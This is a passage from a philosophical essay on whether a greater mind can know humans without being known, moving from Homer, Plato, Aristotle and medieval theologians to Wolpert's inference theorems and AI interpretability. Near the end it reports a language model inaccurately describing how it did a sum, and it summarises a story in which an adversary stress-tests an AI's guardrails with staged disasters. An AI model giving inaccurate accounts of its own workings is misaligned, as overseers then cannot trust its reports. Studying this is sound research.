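Calypso's own feelings may explain more. She has just promised to give Odysseus the advice she would follow herself if she were in the same need (5.188–191), so she has tried to put herself in his place. But in his place she would want to be safe and never grow old. She also argues as though he were choosing between two women on their merits. He grants her the comparison, but it makes no difference because Penelope is the person he married. This is hard for Calypso to see because she stands to lose him, and a jilted human lover might argue the same way. If immortality contributes anything, we can't separate its effect from that of her love in this scene.

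Odysseus doesn't fully understand Calypso either. Hermes has brought her an order from Zeus to release him, but she lets Odysseus think the idea is hers. He later tells his hosts that he does not know whether Zeus sent a message or she changed her mind (7.262–263).

### Penelope and the bed

Penelope's shared past with Odysseus gives her a kind of knowledge that neither goddess has. After the suitors are dead, the nurse Eurycleia tells her that the beggar is Odysseus. Penelope replies that a god must have killed them (23.62–64). When Eurycleia mentions the scar she saw on his leg, Penelope says that even a wise woman finds it hard to make out the gods' plans (23.81–82). Odysseus said something similar to Athena.

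Penelope's caution makes sense, since gods in this poem often impersonate people. Athena has walked around Ithaca in the shape of Telemachus (2.383) and has sent Penelope a dream in the shape of her sister (4.795–798). When Athena restores Odysseus's good looks, Telemachus at first insists that his father must be a god playing a trick (16.194–195). Penelope says afterwards that she had always dreaded that some mortal man would come and deceive her with his talk (23.215–217). But since she thought a god had killed the suitors, she also had reason to wonder whether the man sitting opposite her was a god.

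Penelope has already told Telemachus that she and Odysseus have signs that only the two of them know (23.107–110). Now, where the stranger can hear her, she tells Eurycleia to move the bed out of the bedroom and make it up for him (23.177–180). Odysseus is furious. He built that bed himself, and one of its posts is the trunk of an olive tree still rooted in the ground, so nobody could move it without cutting through the trunk (23.183–204). Penelope's knees give way, and she runs to him in tears.

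Penelope and Odysseus are certainly alike. For three years she held off the suitors by weaving a shroud during the day and unpicking it at night (2.93–110), and the trap she sets with the bed is the kind of trick he would play. But she could not identify him by their likeness, because a clever impostor would be cunning too, and twenty years might have changed her husband a great deal. He would still be the man who built the bed. This is close to what Sandis meant in tying knowledge of a person to that person's biography. Athena, who predicted that Odysseus would test his wife, never mentioned Penelope's test of him.

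Penelope's test might not catch a god posing as Odysseus. If the gods know all things, any of them could have described the olive trunk that forms the bedpost. The test works only against a god who can miss things, as Proteus missed the four men hidden under sealskins, or one who never paid attention to the bed. Penelope might be relying on the stranger's anger as well as his knowledge, since she says something that would hurt the man who made the bed, rather than asking a question, and then watches him. But a well-informed god who was also a good actor could pass that test too. She accepts him even though she has no test that would rule out every god.

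### Zeus as a father

These gods' ties to people come mostly from descent, favour and grudges. None of them made Odysseus, so calling them creators and humans their creatures would be misleading. Polyphemus is Poseidon's son, and the Phaeacians, who bring Odysseus home, are also descended from Poseidon (13.130). Zeus is called "father of gods and men" (1.28), and Odysseus's cowherd Philoetius complains that Zeus begets men himself and then has no pity on them (20.201–203).

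A father doesn't design his children, and if he stays away he may know very little about them. But Philoetius accuses Zeus of lacking pity, not of ignorance. He is complaining to a ragged stranger who reminds him of his lost master, Odysseus. The stranger is Odysseus, and the gods will help him take back his house that same day.

### Auerbach's comparison

The literary scholar Erich Auerbach compared Homeric and biblical storytelling in "Odysseus' Scar", the opening chapter of his book *Mimesis* (1946). He starts with the scene in Book 19 where Eurycleia washes the beggar's feet and recognises his scar. When she touches it, Homer breaks off for more than seventy lines to tell how a boar wounded Odysseus when he was young (19.393–466). Auerbach thinks Homer does this to make everything fully visible, not to create suspense. For the same reason, Homer explains where each thing came from and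 has people say what they feel. Auerbach's main biblical example is Genesis 22, in which God orders Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac. Auerbach calls this kind of writing "fraught with background" because the narrator doesn't say where God is speaking from, why he gives the order, or what Abraham thinks during the three days' journey.

This difference affects how much readers can learn about what a god knows. Homer tells us why Poseidon is angry and why Athena is fond of Odysseus, and shows what each of them has missed. In Genesis 22, an angel stops Abraham and says, "now I know that thou art a God-fearing man" (22:12). Taken literally, this means God learned something from the test, but the narrator doesn't say whether to take it literally.

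Auerbach's contrast fits Job less well than Genesis 22. Job talks for many chapters about what he feels, and the opening scene in heaven is nearly as open as a Homeric council of the gods, with the wager spoken aloud. Homer takes more care, though, to explain how such a scene could be known. Odysseus narrates a conversation between Helios and Zeus that, as Kearns points out, he could not have heard, and he explains that Calypso told him about it after hearing it from Hermes (12.389–390). The narrator of Job never explains how he knows what God said to Satan. Auerbach also underrates how much Homer leaves unsaid, at least about Penelope. Scholars still disagree about when she begins to suspect who the beggar is, because Homer doesn't tell us.

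Still, Auerbach's contrast holds for the God who speaks from the whirlwind. Homer's reader could explain in ordinary terms how Athena knows Odysseus. She is like him, she has known him since Troy, and she goes and looks. People get to know one another in the same way, though she can travel faster and disguise herself at will. Her knowledge also has familiar limits. She has to be there, she understands best what she shares with him, and Odysseus is left to suffer without her during the years she keeps out of Poseidon's way. Such knowledge can also be mutual, and Odysseus knows Athena well enough to distrust her.

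Job's God has none of these limits, if Job is right about him. But Job could not say how God knows him, and Maimonides thought no comparison with human knowledge would help. A reader can catch Athena in a mistake, which is partly why her successes are convincing. Nobody in the Book of Job can check God's knowledge in the same way, so Job has to take it on trust. He gives no sign that God would need to resemble him to know him, whereas resemblance is the first thing Athena mentions.

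## If we cannot know a mind, can it still know us?

Job could not find God in any direction, yet he was sure that God knew the way he took. Plato's *Parmenides*, a dialogue from the fourth century BCE, contains an argument that anyone in Job's position must be wrong about this. The elderly philosopher Parmenides questions a young Socrates about the theory of Forms. A Form is what makes things of one kind what they are. A beautiful face, for example, is beautiful because it shares in the Form of Beauty. Forms never change, and they exist apart from the things around us. Parmenides argues that if they are as separate as Socrates thinks, humans cannot know them. It also follows, he says, that the gods cannot know humans, which he finds even more fearful.

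### Plato's two worlds

The argument occupies 133b–134e in the standard numbering. In the English version on Perseus, an online library of ancient texts, it goes roughly like this:

1. No Form exists among us. If one did, it would no longer be a Form.
2. Forms stand in relation only to other Forms, and things among us only to other things among us. A human master is the master of a human slave, not of slavery itself, while mastery itself is mastery of slavery itself.
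3. Knowledge follows the same pattern. Knowledge itself is knowledge of Forms, and the knowledge we have is of things among us.
4. So we do not know any Forms.
5. Knowledge itself is far more accurate than ours, and if anyone has it, God does.
6. So God does not know us "or anything of our world", and does not rule us either.

Parmenides derives both our ignorance of the gods (step 4) and their ignorance of us (step 6) from step 2, without using step 4 to reach step 6. Step 2 makes two claims, and someone could accept either without the other. If things among us related only to one another, but Forms could relate to anything, we could never know the gods, but nothing would stop them from knowing us. The barrier runs both ways only because Parmenides assumes so in step 2, and he gives only one example, the master and the slave.

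Scholars disagree about how bad the argument is. Francis Cornford called it "almost grossly fallacious". Sandra Peterson reconstructed it so that the conclusion follows from the premises, but admitted that she could not yet say where Plato thought it went wrong. Matthew Duncombe also defends it as a fair reduction of the theory of Forms to absurdity. Plato probably believed there was an answer, since Parmenides hints at a long and elaborate proof that would supply one, and adds that without Forms there could be no rational discussion.

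If step 2 covers every relation, it assumes that knowledge cannot cross from one world to the other, and no believer in Forms would grant that. If it covers only pairs like master and slave, it is much more plausible, but then Parmenides needs to show that knowledge and its object are such a pair. They don't seem to be. Neither a master nor a slave can exist without the other, but Ruth's mother died in March whether or not anyone knew it. So even if a master and slave must belong to the same world, it doesn't follow that a knower and what it knows must too.

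Other critics reject only the claim about things among us. Charles Kahn points out that legal ownership and physical intimidation bind a human slave to a master, whereas the Forms of mastery and slavery are linked by definition. This objection may preserve our knowledge of the Forms, but not the gods' knowledge of us, because their ignorance rests on the claim that Forms relate only to Forms. Someone who gave up only the human half of step 2 could end up with one-way knowledge in the wrong direction, where we know about the divine world and the gods know nothing of ours.

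Inwood (2015) raises the objection that matters most for the gods in *The Greatest Difficulty*. He argues that God's knowledge would be a very noble instance of the Form of knowledge, not the Form itself. A limit on what the Form can relate to would therefore not limit God, just as a limit on what tallness can relate to does not limit a tall man. Inwood also thinks that Parmenides confuses two sorts of relation. I can punch a particular slave but not slavery, whereas I can dislike or think about either. In his view, knowing is like disliking and thinking, so a mind in one realm can know things in the other. Inwood adds that anyone who knows that there are two realms must already know something about both, which is a problem for anyone who claims to know that step 2 is true.

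I think these objections defeat the argument, but someone who believes in a god so separate from us still has to explain how that god would know us.

### Does a knower have to resemble what it knows?

One mind may know another because the two have something in common, as Athena and Odysseus are both cunning. The *like-knows-like principle* is the stronger claim that a mind can know only what it resembles. If it is true, a mind with nothing in common with us cannot know us, however powerful it is.

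Xenophanes, a Greek poet and philosopher born in the sixth century BCE, seems to have rejected the principle in the case of god. He mocked people for picturing gods in their own likeness, saying that Thracians give their gods blue eyes and red hair, and that horses, if they could draw, would draw gods that looked like horses. His own greatest god resembles mortals in neither body nor thought, yet the whole of this god sees, thinks and hears, apparently without separate organs for each. Xenophanes also said that no human has ever known the clear truth about the gods or ever will. So more than a century before Plato wrote the *Parmenides*, he seems to have described a god that knows us although it is unlike us and we cannot clearly know it. But in the surviving lines he does not say how much this god sees, or how a mind that does not think as we do would understand our thoughts.

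Empedocles, who lived in Sicily in the fifth century BCE, gave the principle a physical basis. He held that everything consists of earth, water, air and fire, which a force called Love brings together and a force called Strife drives apart, and that humans contain all six. He wrote that we see earth by earth and water by water, and that we perceive love by love and strife by strife. He also thought that things give off streams of matter, which we perceive when they fit the passages in our sense organs.

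Empedocles also believed that Love periodically wins completely. Everything then blends into a perfect sphere, which he called a god, and Strife is left outside. Aristotle objected, in both the *Metaphysics* (1000b) and *On the Soul* (410b), that if like knows like, a god with no Strife in it cannot know Strife, though every mortal can. The most blessed being would therefore be less wise than any mortal.

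Aristotle expected his readers to find this absurd, but a follower of Empedocles could accept it. A god of pure love might be unable to understand Ruth's quarrel with her mother over the house. On this view, a mind may miss things about us because it lacks our faults, and making it more perfect would make it miss more.

Another of Aristotle's objections is harder to answer (410a). Empedocles held that bone is a mixture of elements in a fixed ratio. A soul that contained the elements could know the elements, but to know bone it would need the ratio too, and to know a man it would apparently need a man inside it. Having the same ingredients as a thing explains only how the soul could know those ingredients. In the same way, someone who has felt anger, relief and shame has felt everything that goes into Ruth's grief, but does not yet know how these feelings combine in her. Likeness is also not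 enough to produce knowledge, since, as Aristotle remarks, hair and bones do not seem to perceive anything, whatever they consist of.

In Aristotle's own theory, the knower starts out unlike the thing it knows and becomes like it by coming to know it. A sense takes on the form of what it perceives without the matter, as wax takes the imprint of a ring without the gold (424a). When we think of a stone, its form is in the soul and the stone is not (431b). Aristotle says that the intellect must have no definite character of its own beforehand, because such a character would get in the way (429a). If he is right, a mind that starts out unlike us could still know us if it were able to take on the right forms. This leaves open whether the form of a pain includes how the pain feels.

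Oddly, then, Aristotle's own god seems to know less about us than Empedocles' god does. In Book 12 of the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle asks what a perfect mind would think about (1074b). If it thought about nothing, it would be no more admirable than someone asleep. If it thought about something other than itself, its worth would depend on that thing, and some things are better not seen. So it thinks about the best thing there is, which is itself, and its thinking is "a thinking of thinking". On the most straightforward reading, this god does not know that Ruth exists. Thomas Aquinas replied that a god who fully understands himself also understands everything that depends on him, but Aristotle does not say this here.

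Aristotle's god is ignorant of us because attending to us would be beneath it, not because it is separated from us as Parmenides' worlds are from each other, or because it is missing an ingredient. This assumes that knowing about lesser things makes a mind worse, which seems false of the minds we are familiar with. A parent's mind is no worse for knowing when a baby last ate. Even if the assumption were true, it would imply only that a perfect mind would not know us, and a mind greater than ours need not be perfect.

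### Alice and Bob

None of these arguments rules out one-way knowledge, but their failure does not show that it is possible. To show that, it helps to have a definition of knowledge precise enough to use in proofs. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) gives a minimal definition that covers observing, predicting and remembering.

Wolpert starts with a set of possible universes, each a complete history from beginning to end. An *inference device* is a pair of functions on this set. The question function, *X*, gives the device's setup in each universe, including the question it faces. The answer function, *Y*, gives its answer, which is always yes or no. A person can be a device, and so can bathroom scales together with the person reading them. Wolpert makes no assumptions about what goes on inside a device.

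Let *Γ* be a quantity that varies between universes. A device *weakly infers* *Γ* if, for every value *γ* that *Γ* can take, there is a setting *x* such that in every universe *u* where *X(u) = x*, the device answers yes if *Γ(u) = γ* and no otherwise.

For example, on a given Sunday Ruth might answer the telephone, let it ring or unplug it. Her neighbour weakly infers which she does if, for each of these three possibilities, there is a way of asking him about it that he would answer correctly in every possible universe where someone asked him that way. He need not know Ruth's reasons or even understand the question. Since *X* and *Y* can be any functions, the inferring can be built into the choice of *Y*, so a camera pointed at Ruth's face might count as inferring her mood. Weak inference is therefore best seen as necessary but not sufficient for infallible knowledge of a quantity, which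 means that where weak inference is impossible, infallible knowledge is too.

No device can infer everything. If one is asked, "Will you answer no to this question?", either answer is false. Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All* applies a version of this argument to Laplace's demon, an imaginary intellect that calculates the whole future from the position and velocity of every particle. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson says in the article that it had always seemed obvious to him that being part of the universe limits what one can predict about it.

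More surprisingly, Wolpert proved that two *distinguishable* devices cannot both weakly infer each other's answers. Two devices are distinguishable if every setting of one can occur together with every setting of the other, so what we ask one never limits what we can ask the other.

To prove it, suppose Alice and Bob could. Then Alice has a setting in which she is always right about "Is Bob's answer no?", and Bob has one in which he is always right about "Is Alice's answer yes?" Because Alice and Bob are distinguishable, both can have these settings at once in some possible universe. In that universe, they must give one of four pairs of answers.

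| Alice's answer | Bob's answer | Alice is | Bob is |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | wrong | right |
| yes | no | right | wrong |
| no | yes | right | wrong |
| no | no | wrong | right |

If both say yes, for example, Alice is wrong because she has claimed that Bob's answer is no, and Bob is right because he has claimed that hers is yes. Alice is right only when their answers differ and Bob only when they match, so exactly one of them is wrong every time. This contradicts the assumption that neither is ever wrong. The argument does not depend on intelligence, computing power or the laws of physics.

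If a greater mind could infallibly infer our answers, and the two of us were distinguishable, we could not infallibly infer its answers. We should therefore expect a mind that knew us that well to be somewhat inscrutable, which reverses the original worry that a mind we cannot know cannot know us.

Wolpert also shows that inference can be possible in one direction but not the other. Imagine a grid in which each square is a universe containing a purple particle and a yellow particle, each with its spin pointing up or down. The purple device's setting is the column and its answer is the purple spin, while the yellow device's setting is the row and its answer is the yellow spin. Suppose the two spins agree in every square of the first column and disagree in every square of the second. When the purple device is set to the first column, its answer is up exactly when the yellow spin is up, and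 when it is set to the second, its answer is up exactly when the yellow spin is down. The purple device can therefore infer the yellow spin. The yellow device cannot infer the purple spin in the same way, because it would need a row in which the spins always agree, and every row crosses the second column.

Since particles can do this, the knower needs no intelligence. The theorem rules out infallible inference in both directions at once, but it does not make the greater mind the knower. Weak inference does not rank minds from lower to higher. Wolpert proves that a device can infer an exact copy of itself that cannot infer it back. He also constructs three devices, distinguishable in pairs, where the first infers the second, the second infers the third and the third infers the first.

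The theorem also still allows a good deal of imperfect knowledge on both sides. Wolpert measures accuracy on a scale where 1 means always right and 0 means no better than tossing a coin. In the simplest case, Alice and Bob each face one of two questions, chosen by independent fair coin tosses. The product of their accuracies then cannot exceed 1/4. Both can reach 1/2 if each is always right about one question and guesses at the other. But if Alice is always right, Bob's accuracy falls to 0, because whether their answers match then depends entirely on which question she faces, and Bob's question is independent of hers.

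Most of what people want to know about one another does not involve this circularity, where each person's answer is about the other's. Alice and Bob could still know each other's birthdays, fears and plans. The theorem concerns only correct answers, so it does not show whether either could know how the other feels from the inside.

Wolpert also defines a stronger kind of inference, in which one device can emulate another by working out what the other would answer at any setting. No two devices can do this to each other, even if they are not distinguishable, so at most one device in a universe could emulate all the rest. Wolpert jokes that his results amount to a "monotheism theorem", but they do not show that such a device exists. If it were a physical system that lasted through time, it would also have to be infinite, and it could emulate all the rest for only a moment.

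Wolpert's proofs assume that both devices are inside the universe they draw conclusions about. His limits would therefore apply to Proteus on his beach and to any artificial mind that humans build. They would not apply to a God outside the universe, because the proofs depend on the knower's own answer being one of the facts about that universe. So the theorem neither supports nor undermines Job's belief that God knows him.

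### How complex does a predictor have to be?

A mind might also have to be more complex than we are to predict us. Shane Legg proved a result that seems to suggest this in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). He studies endless sequences of 0s and 1s, which could record, say, whether Ruth answers the telephone each Sunday. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. A predictor is a program that looks at the sequence so far and guesses the next symbol, and it learns the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

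Legg proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* must itself have a complexity of about *n* or more. A complexity only slightly above *n* is enough.

Nothing much simpler will do, because for any predictor we can write a program that runs it and outputs the opposite of each guess. The predictor gets every symbol of that output wrong. For example, the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on can defeat a predictor that always expects the last symbol to repeat. The program needs to contain only the predictor and a brief instruction to reverse its guesses, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. Every predictor therefore fails on some sequence about as complex as itself, much as it might fail on a person determined to defy it. Legg allows his predictors unlimited time and memory, so a mind that simply ran faster than ours would still have this limit.

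We might be able to predict a more complex mind in some respects. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it is about learning *every* sequence up to some complexity, and Legg also proves that very simple predictors can learn some sequences of arbitrarily high complexity. For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 will learn any sequence that eventually settles into 0s, however complicated its beginning. Similarly, Ruth's neighbour predicted her Sundays without being more complex than Ruth. A more complex mind also wouldn't necessarily be able to predict us, since even a very long program can be useless at prediction.

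The sequences that require complex predictors are also unlikely to resemble human lives. Legg shows that a single simple predictor can learn every sequence in which, from some point on, computing the first *n* symbols takes fewer than 2*ⁿ* steps. For the first hundred symbols, that limit is 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which is probably more than a human brain performs in a lifetime. So if a program could generate human behaviour, this theorem gives no reason to think that only a very complex mind could predict it. But Legg's predictor is too slow to be practical. By the hundredth symbol, it would be running more than 10³⁰ programs, each with a limit of at least 10³⁰ steps. It is also guaranteed to stop making mistakes only eventually, and that might be long after the person had died.

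Legg's last theorem limits what we could prove about such a mind. In any consistent formal system able to state the claim, for any level of complexity above some threshold, nobody can prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to that level, even when it does. He estimates that for reasonable choices the threshold is only about 1,000 bits. So if a greater mind had this ability, we could watch it predict one person after another correctly and still be unable to prove that it had the ability.

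## Does making something give knowledge of it?

In the chapter where Job asks whether God has eyes of flesh, he also reminds God that God made him, shaping him like clay, curdling him like cheese and knitting him together with bones and sinews (10:9–11). Job is pleading for his life, arguing that it makes little sense to make a man so carefully and then destroy him. But having made Job might also explain how God knows him. *Maker's knowledge* is knowledge of a thing that comes from designing or producing it rather than observing it. A greater mind with such knowledge of us would not need to resemble us or watch us.

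### The water clock

Maimonides explains the idea in Part 3, chapter 21 of the *Guide*. An artisan builds a box in which running water moves weights to show how many hours have passed. The artisan knows how the water will run and when each little ball will drop because he planned it that way. An onlooker learns something new from every movement but cannot know any of them before it happens, so if the movements never ended, his knowledge would never be complete.

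Maimonides compares all our knowledge of the world to an onlooker's knowledge of an object, and God's to that of the artisan who made it. Because things depend on God's knowledge, and not the other way around as with ours, God never has to learn anything and does not change when things do.

The comparison understates what the onlooker can know. Maimonides grants that he may eventually understand the machinery fully, and from then on he could predict the next ball as well as the artisan can. The comparison also overstates what the artisan knows. If a thread sticks, he will be wrong about what the clock is doing until he looks. Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), compares a man's shopping list with the record a detective makes while following him around the shop. If the record doesn't match the basket, the detective has made a mistake in writing it, but if the list doesn't match, the man has made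 a mistake in his shopping. The artisan's plan is like the list, and he can know from it what the clock does only if he built the clock correctly. Maimonides would reply that God doesn't build things incorrectly, though he also says that proof is impossible on this subject.

Thomas Aquinas also compares God to an artisan in his *Summa Theologiae*, in the articles beginning with *Whether God knows things other than Himself by proper knowledge* (Thomistic Institute text). A builder knows a house before it exists, he says, while others learn about it from the finished building (I.14.8). He adds that knowledge alone produces nothing, because the same knowledge can serve opposite ends. A doctor who knows which dose cures also knows which dose kills, and has to choose between them. Aquinas concludes that God's knowledge causes things only when God also wills them.

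Aquinas (I.14.6) considers an objection similar to the argument in the *Parmenides*. The objection is that God is as distant from creatures as they are from God, so if they cannot know what God is, God cannot know what they are. Aquinas answers that the relation is not symmetrical, because God contains every perfection that creatures have. In his example, whoever knows the number six also knows three, but not the other way round. His argument supports one-way knowledge only if the greater mind contains everything the lesser one has, and a mind different in kind from ours might not.

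The Italian philosopher Giambattista Vico turned maker's knowledge into a general principle in 1710. He wrote that the true and the made are convertible, meaning that a mind fully knows only what it has made. In his view, only God fully knows nature, because God made it, but humans can be certain about mathematics because we construct it ourselves. In the *New Science* (first published in 1725), Vico argued that we can also understand laws and nations, because humans made them and we can find their principles in our own minds. Yet he observed at the end of that book that people built these institutions while pursuing much narrower aims, and he credited the result to providence. If people did not know what they were making, it is hard to see how making it gave them knowledge of it.

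### Does God know Job, or only people like him?

A clockmaker who builds forty clocks to one design knows how they all work, but he can't learn from the design how the ninth differs from the tenth. If God knows people through a plan, he might likewise know only how people work in general, and not how one person differs from another.

The Persian philosopher Avicenna, who died in 1037, held that God knows particular things "in a universal way". His standard example was an eclipse. Al-Ghazali explains the example in *Tahafut al-Falasifa* (*The Incoherence of the Philosophers*) before attacking it. God knows that the paths of the sun and moon cross at two points, that the moon sometimes hides the sun there, how much of the sun it hides, and for how long. All this is true before, during and after the eclipse. But "it will happen", "it is happening" and "it has happened" are true at different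 times, and a mind that always knew which was true would have to change. Since Avicenna's God cannot change, he knows everything about the eclipse except whether it is happening now.

Al-Ghazali thinks the consequences for people are much worse. Telling Zaid from Amr means picking out this man rather than that one, which requires senses and a position in space. A pure intellect would know only man in general, with his limbs and faculties. It could not know whether Zaid obeys God, or even that Muhammad had proclaimed his prophecy. Job would be wrong to call God a watcher of men, because God would know what happens to a man who loses everything but not that it had happened to Job or anyone else.

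Scholars disagree about whether Avicenna believed that God knows individual things. Kaukua (2022), in *Future contingency and God's knowledge of particulars in Avicenna*, describes an influential reading by Michael Marmura, on which God knows only kinds of things, except in the heavens, where each body is the only member of its kind. Kaukua rejects this reading because, in notes compiled after Avicenna's death, Avicenna says that God knows individuals through their causes. In one of his examples, someone who knows that infected matter in the veins always causes a fever, and that a certain person has such an infection, can judge that this person has a fever. A human doctor soon loses track, because those causes have earlier causes, and so on without end. God knows the whole series because it begins with him.

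On Kaukua's reading, God knows about Job's boils and what Job will say about them, but this means Job could not have said anything else. Avicenna held that a complete cause makes its effect necessary, and he included human choices, so the outcome of Satan's wager was fixed before Satan proposed it. This may also not be knowledge of Job himself. "The man in Uz who lost seven thousand sheep and ten children in one day" presumably describes only one man, but someone could work out that such a man exists without having picked him out. God does tell Satan that there is "none like him in the earth" (1:8), which would make Job, like the sun, the only member of his kind.

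The article *God's Knowledge of the Particulars* objects that al-Ghazali and Marmura both judge whether Avicenna's God knows particulars by how he is supposed to know them. They find Avicenna's explanation inadequate and conclude that his God doesn't know particulars. But Avicenna may have sincerely held that God knows Job and failed to explain how.

Al-Ghazali offers several solutions. When a man walks from your right side to your left, he moves and you don't. In the same way, God's knowledge of the eclipse might stay the same while its relation to the eclipse changes. Brenet (2020), in *Relation as Key to God's Knowledge of Particulars in the Tahāfut al-Tahāfut*, treats this idea of relation as central to the dispute. Al-Ghazali also says that if you knew tonight that Zaid would arrive at sunrise, and kept that knowledge, it would still be enough at sunrise and afterwards. But you would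 seem to need to know that sunrise had come as well, since the prisoner in the cellar could remember the time of Zaid's arrival perfectly and still not know that Zaid was upstairs.

He also points out that Avicenna already holds that God knows animals and lifeless matter by a single act of knowledge, and these differ from each other far more than an eclipse differs from itself an hour later. Finally, he asks why God shouldn't change, since the philosophers he is attacking believed that the world is eternal and yet changes. He suggests that events might cause God to know them, as a coloured object causes us to see it when we open our eyes. This would not be a defect, because knowing everything that happens is a perfection. A God who knew Job in this way would know him partly by observing him, even if God had also made him.

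Gersonides, a Jewish philosopher and astronomer born in Provence in 1288, accepted much of what al-Ghazali found intolerable, and one opponent renamed his main work, *The Wars of the Lord*, "Wars against the Lord". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gersonides*, he held that God knows particulars only insofar as they are ordered. God knows that individuals exist but not what makes each one distinct. God therefore does not know Gersonides as an individual, but Gersonides can still benefit from the care God gives to humans and to philosophers. He found this view of providence in Elihu's speeches and defended it in his commentary on Job.

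Gersonides wanted to protect human freedom. He thought that if God knew in advance what someone would choose, that person could not choose otherwise, so he concluded that God knows only that either choice is possible. This fits the wager over Job fairly well, because God could not have known whether Job would curse him. But if God knows Job only as a member of his species, God also could not learn afterwards that Job in particular had held out.

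Aquinas rejects both the general order and the eclipse forecaster as models of God's knowledge (I.14.11). Someone who knows Socrates only as a white man and the son of Sophroniscus doesn't know this particular man, and more descriptions won't help, because his matter makes him this man. A human artisan gives a new form to existing bronze, so his plan covers only the form. God makes the matter too, and his knowledge "extends as far as His causality extends". An artisan who produced the whole of a thing would know it as an individual in the same way.

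On Aquinas's account, then, God knows Job himself, and not only the type he belongs to. However, the account relies on a kind of looking as well as on making. To explain how God knows what is still in our future, Aquinas says that God sees all of time at once, as someone on a height sees the whole road while a traveller cannot see the people behind him (I.14.13). The account also works only for a mind that makes things from nothing. Athena could not know Odysseus in this way, and aliens who had designed the first humans from chemicals found on Earth could not know humans in this way either.

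### A parent, a novelist and a bridge

Ruth's mother produced all of Ruth, including her matter, but this gave her no knowledge of how Ruth's liver worked or what sort of person Ruth would be. She learned what she knew about Ruth by living with her, and she might still have misjudged how Ruth would feel about selling the house. So producing the whole of a thing is not enough to give knowledge of it. Aquinas's God differs from a mother because he causes things *by* knowing them.

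A novelist comes closer to this. If she writes that her heroine cried at the bank, then the heroine cried at the bank, and no evidence could prove her wrong. But novelists sometimes say that their characters surprise them. Tolstoy liked to tell how Pushkin, the author of *Eugene Onegin*, remarked that his heroine Tatyana had got married, which he would never have expected of her. Presumably Pushkin had given her a certain character and only later saw what followed from it, since he couldn't have found this out by watching her. He knew her better than God knows anyone on Gersonides' view, but she wasn't a real woman, so nobody felt her disappointment.

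Engineers can finish making something and still not know how it will behave. London's Millennium Bridge opened in June 2000 and swayed so much from side to side that it closed two days later. As it moved, people adjusted their steps to keep their balance, which made it sway more. The engineers had designed the whole bridge but not the people walking across it, so they had to learn about this effect by watching and testing, like Maimonides's onlooker.

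Making something therefore seems to give knowledge only of the features that the maker's own knowledge settled. Aquinas's God settles every feature in this way, the engineers settled a great many, and Ruth's mother settled hardly any.

### Makers who have to look

If AI ever becomes a mind greater than ours, humans will have made it. *Alignment is the problem of God's love*, a post on the blog interfluidity, describes the attempt to make AI share our values as an attempt to bring about a just and loving god "whose full contours we can't understand". If that is right, making something does not always give knowledge of it. Odak notes in *The Technical Book of Job* that in Genesis God creates by speaking, so that every word becomes an act. Engineers have no such power over a neural network, the kind of program behind present AI systems.

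Engineers who build a large neural network choose its general structure, the examples it will learn from and a way of measuring its errors. A training procedure then adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, to reduce those errors. The engineers can print out any of these numbers, but they didn't choose them one by one and can't tell from the design what each contributes, so there is much about the network that they don't know even though they made it.

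The people who make a neural network have to study it afterwards to find out how it works, which is called interpretability research. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, traced some of what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. When it added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. So the researchers knew something about this calculation that the model described incorrectly.

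Unlike the onlooker at the clock, the researchers could also interfere with the model's workings. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, they found a representation of the word "rabbit" before the second line began. When they suppressed it, the line ended in "habit" instead. This is good evidence that the model had planned its rhyme. But the researchers said their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured just part of the computation.

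AI systems did not make us, so they have no maker's knowledge of us. They do have an unusual connection with us, because engineers train them largely on human writing. But coming from people is not enough to give something knowledge of them, since a footprint also comes from a person and has no knowledge. If this origin gives a system knowledge, that must be because of how the writing changes the system.

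Training rewards a language model for predicting the next piece of text, and what people write depends on what they believe and want. From thousands of letters by estranged daughters, a model might learn that anger and remorse often come together, and why such a daughter might refuse to speak at a funeral. This is an onlooker's knowledge, but less direct, because the model learns from what people have written rather than from watching them. Its knowledge would also have gaps where people leave things out of their writing. Ruth's notes to the mourners all say how lovely the service was, and she has never written about letting the telephone ring.

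What a model learns in this way is also mostly general. Before Ruth writes to it, the model knows her as a member of several groups, much as Gersonides' God knew Gersonides. If she then tells it about her mother, it has evidence about her in particular, as a pen friend would. But that knowledge comes from her messages, and the model's origin only helps it interpret them.

Vico thought that we could understand human institutions from the inside because minds like ours had made them. Perhaps a model that has absorbed enough of our language acquires some of our ways of thinking, and can partly understand us from the inside too. If so, it would understand us because it had come to resemble us, as Aristotle's wax takes on the shape of a ring, and not because it had made us.

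### Two versions of Job

In her 2019 essay *Good Shepherds*, O'Gieblyn puts the machine in God's place. She begins with the 2016 match of the board game Go in which AlphaGo, a program by Google's DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol. One of AlphaGo's moves was so odd that spectators thought it was a mistake. She writes that even the program's creator could not explain the move, and that nobody can decipher how such programs reach their conclusions. In her account, the biblical Job demands reasons from God and gets a display of superiority. NewPages' review of her later book, *God, Human, Animal, Machine*, says she compares such systems to Calvin's God, whom humans should not question.

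The comparison fits anyone who receives a verdict without an explanation. If a program refuses a man a loan, his friends may reason as Zophar did, that something so well informed must have seen a fault in him. But Job's God had a reason, whereas a program may have nothing that counts as one. The program also did not make the man it judges, and people can inspect it. AlphaGo's developers later checked its calculations and found that it had put the chance of a human playing that move at about one in ten thousand. It had learned from human games what people tend to do, while the experts in the room had not foreseen what it would do. This was a very narrow kind of one-way knowledge, though its developers could at least read the estimate.

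Suchow's *Book of Cron Job*, a short story published in Nature in June 2026, puts the machine in Job's place instead. Cron Job is a blameless AI that serves a body called the Trust. An Adversary, who attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, suggests that Cron Job is good only because of its guardrails. The Trust lets him test it, provided none of its output gets out. Messengers then tell the machine that its words have brought down governments and that its instructions have helped someone make a deadly pathogen. These disasters seem to be staged, but the machine believes they are real and curses the day its makers trained it.

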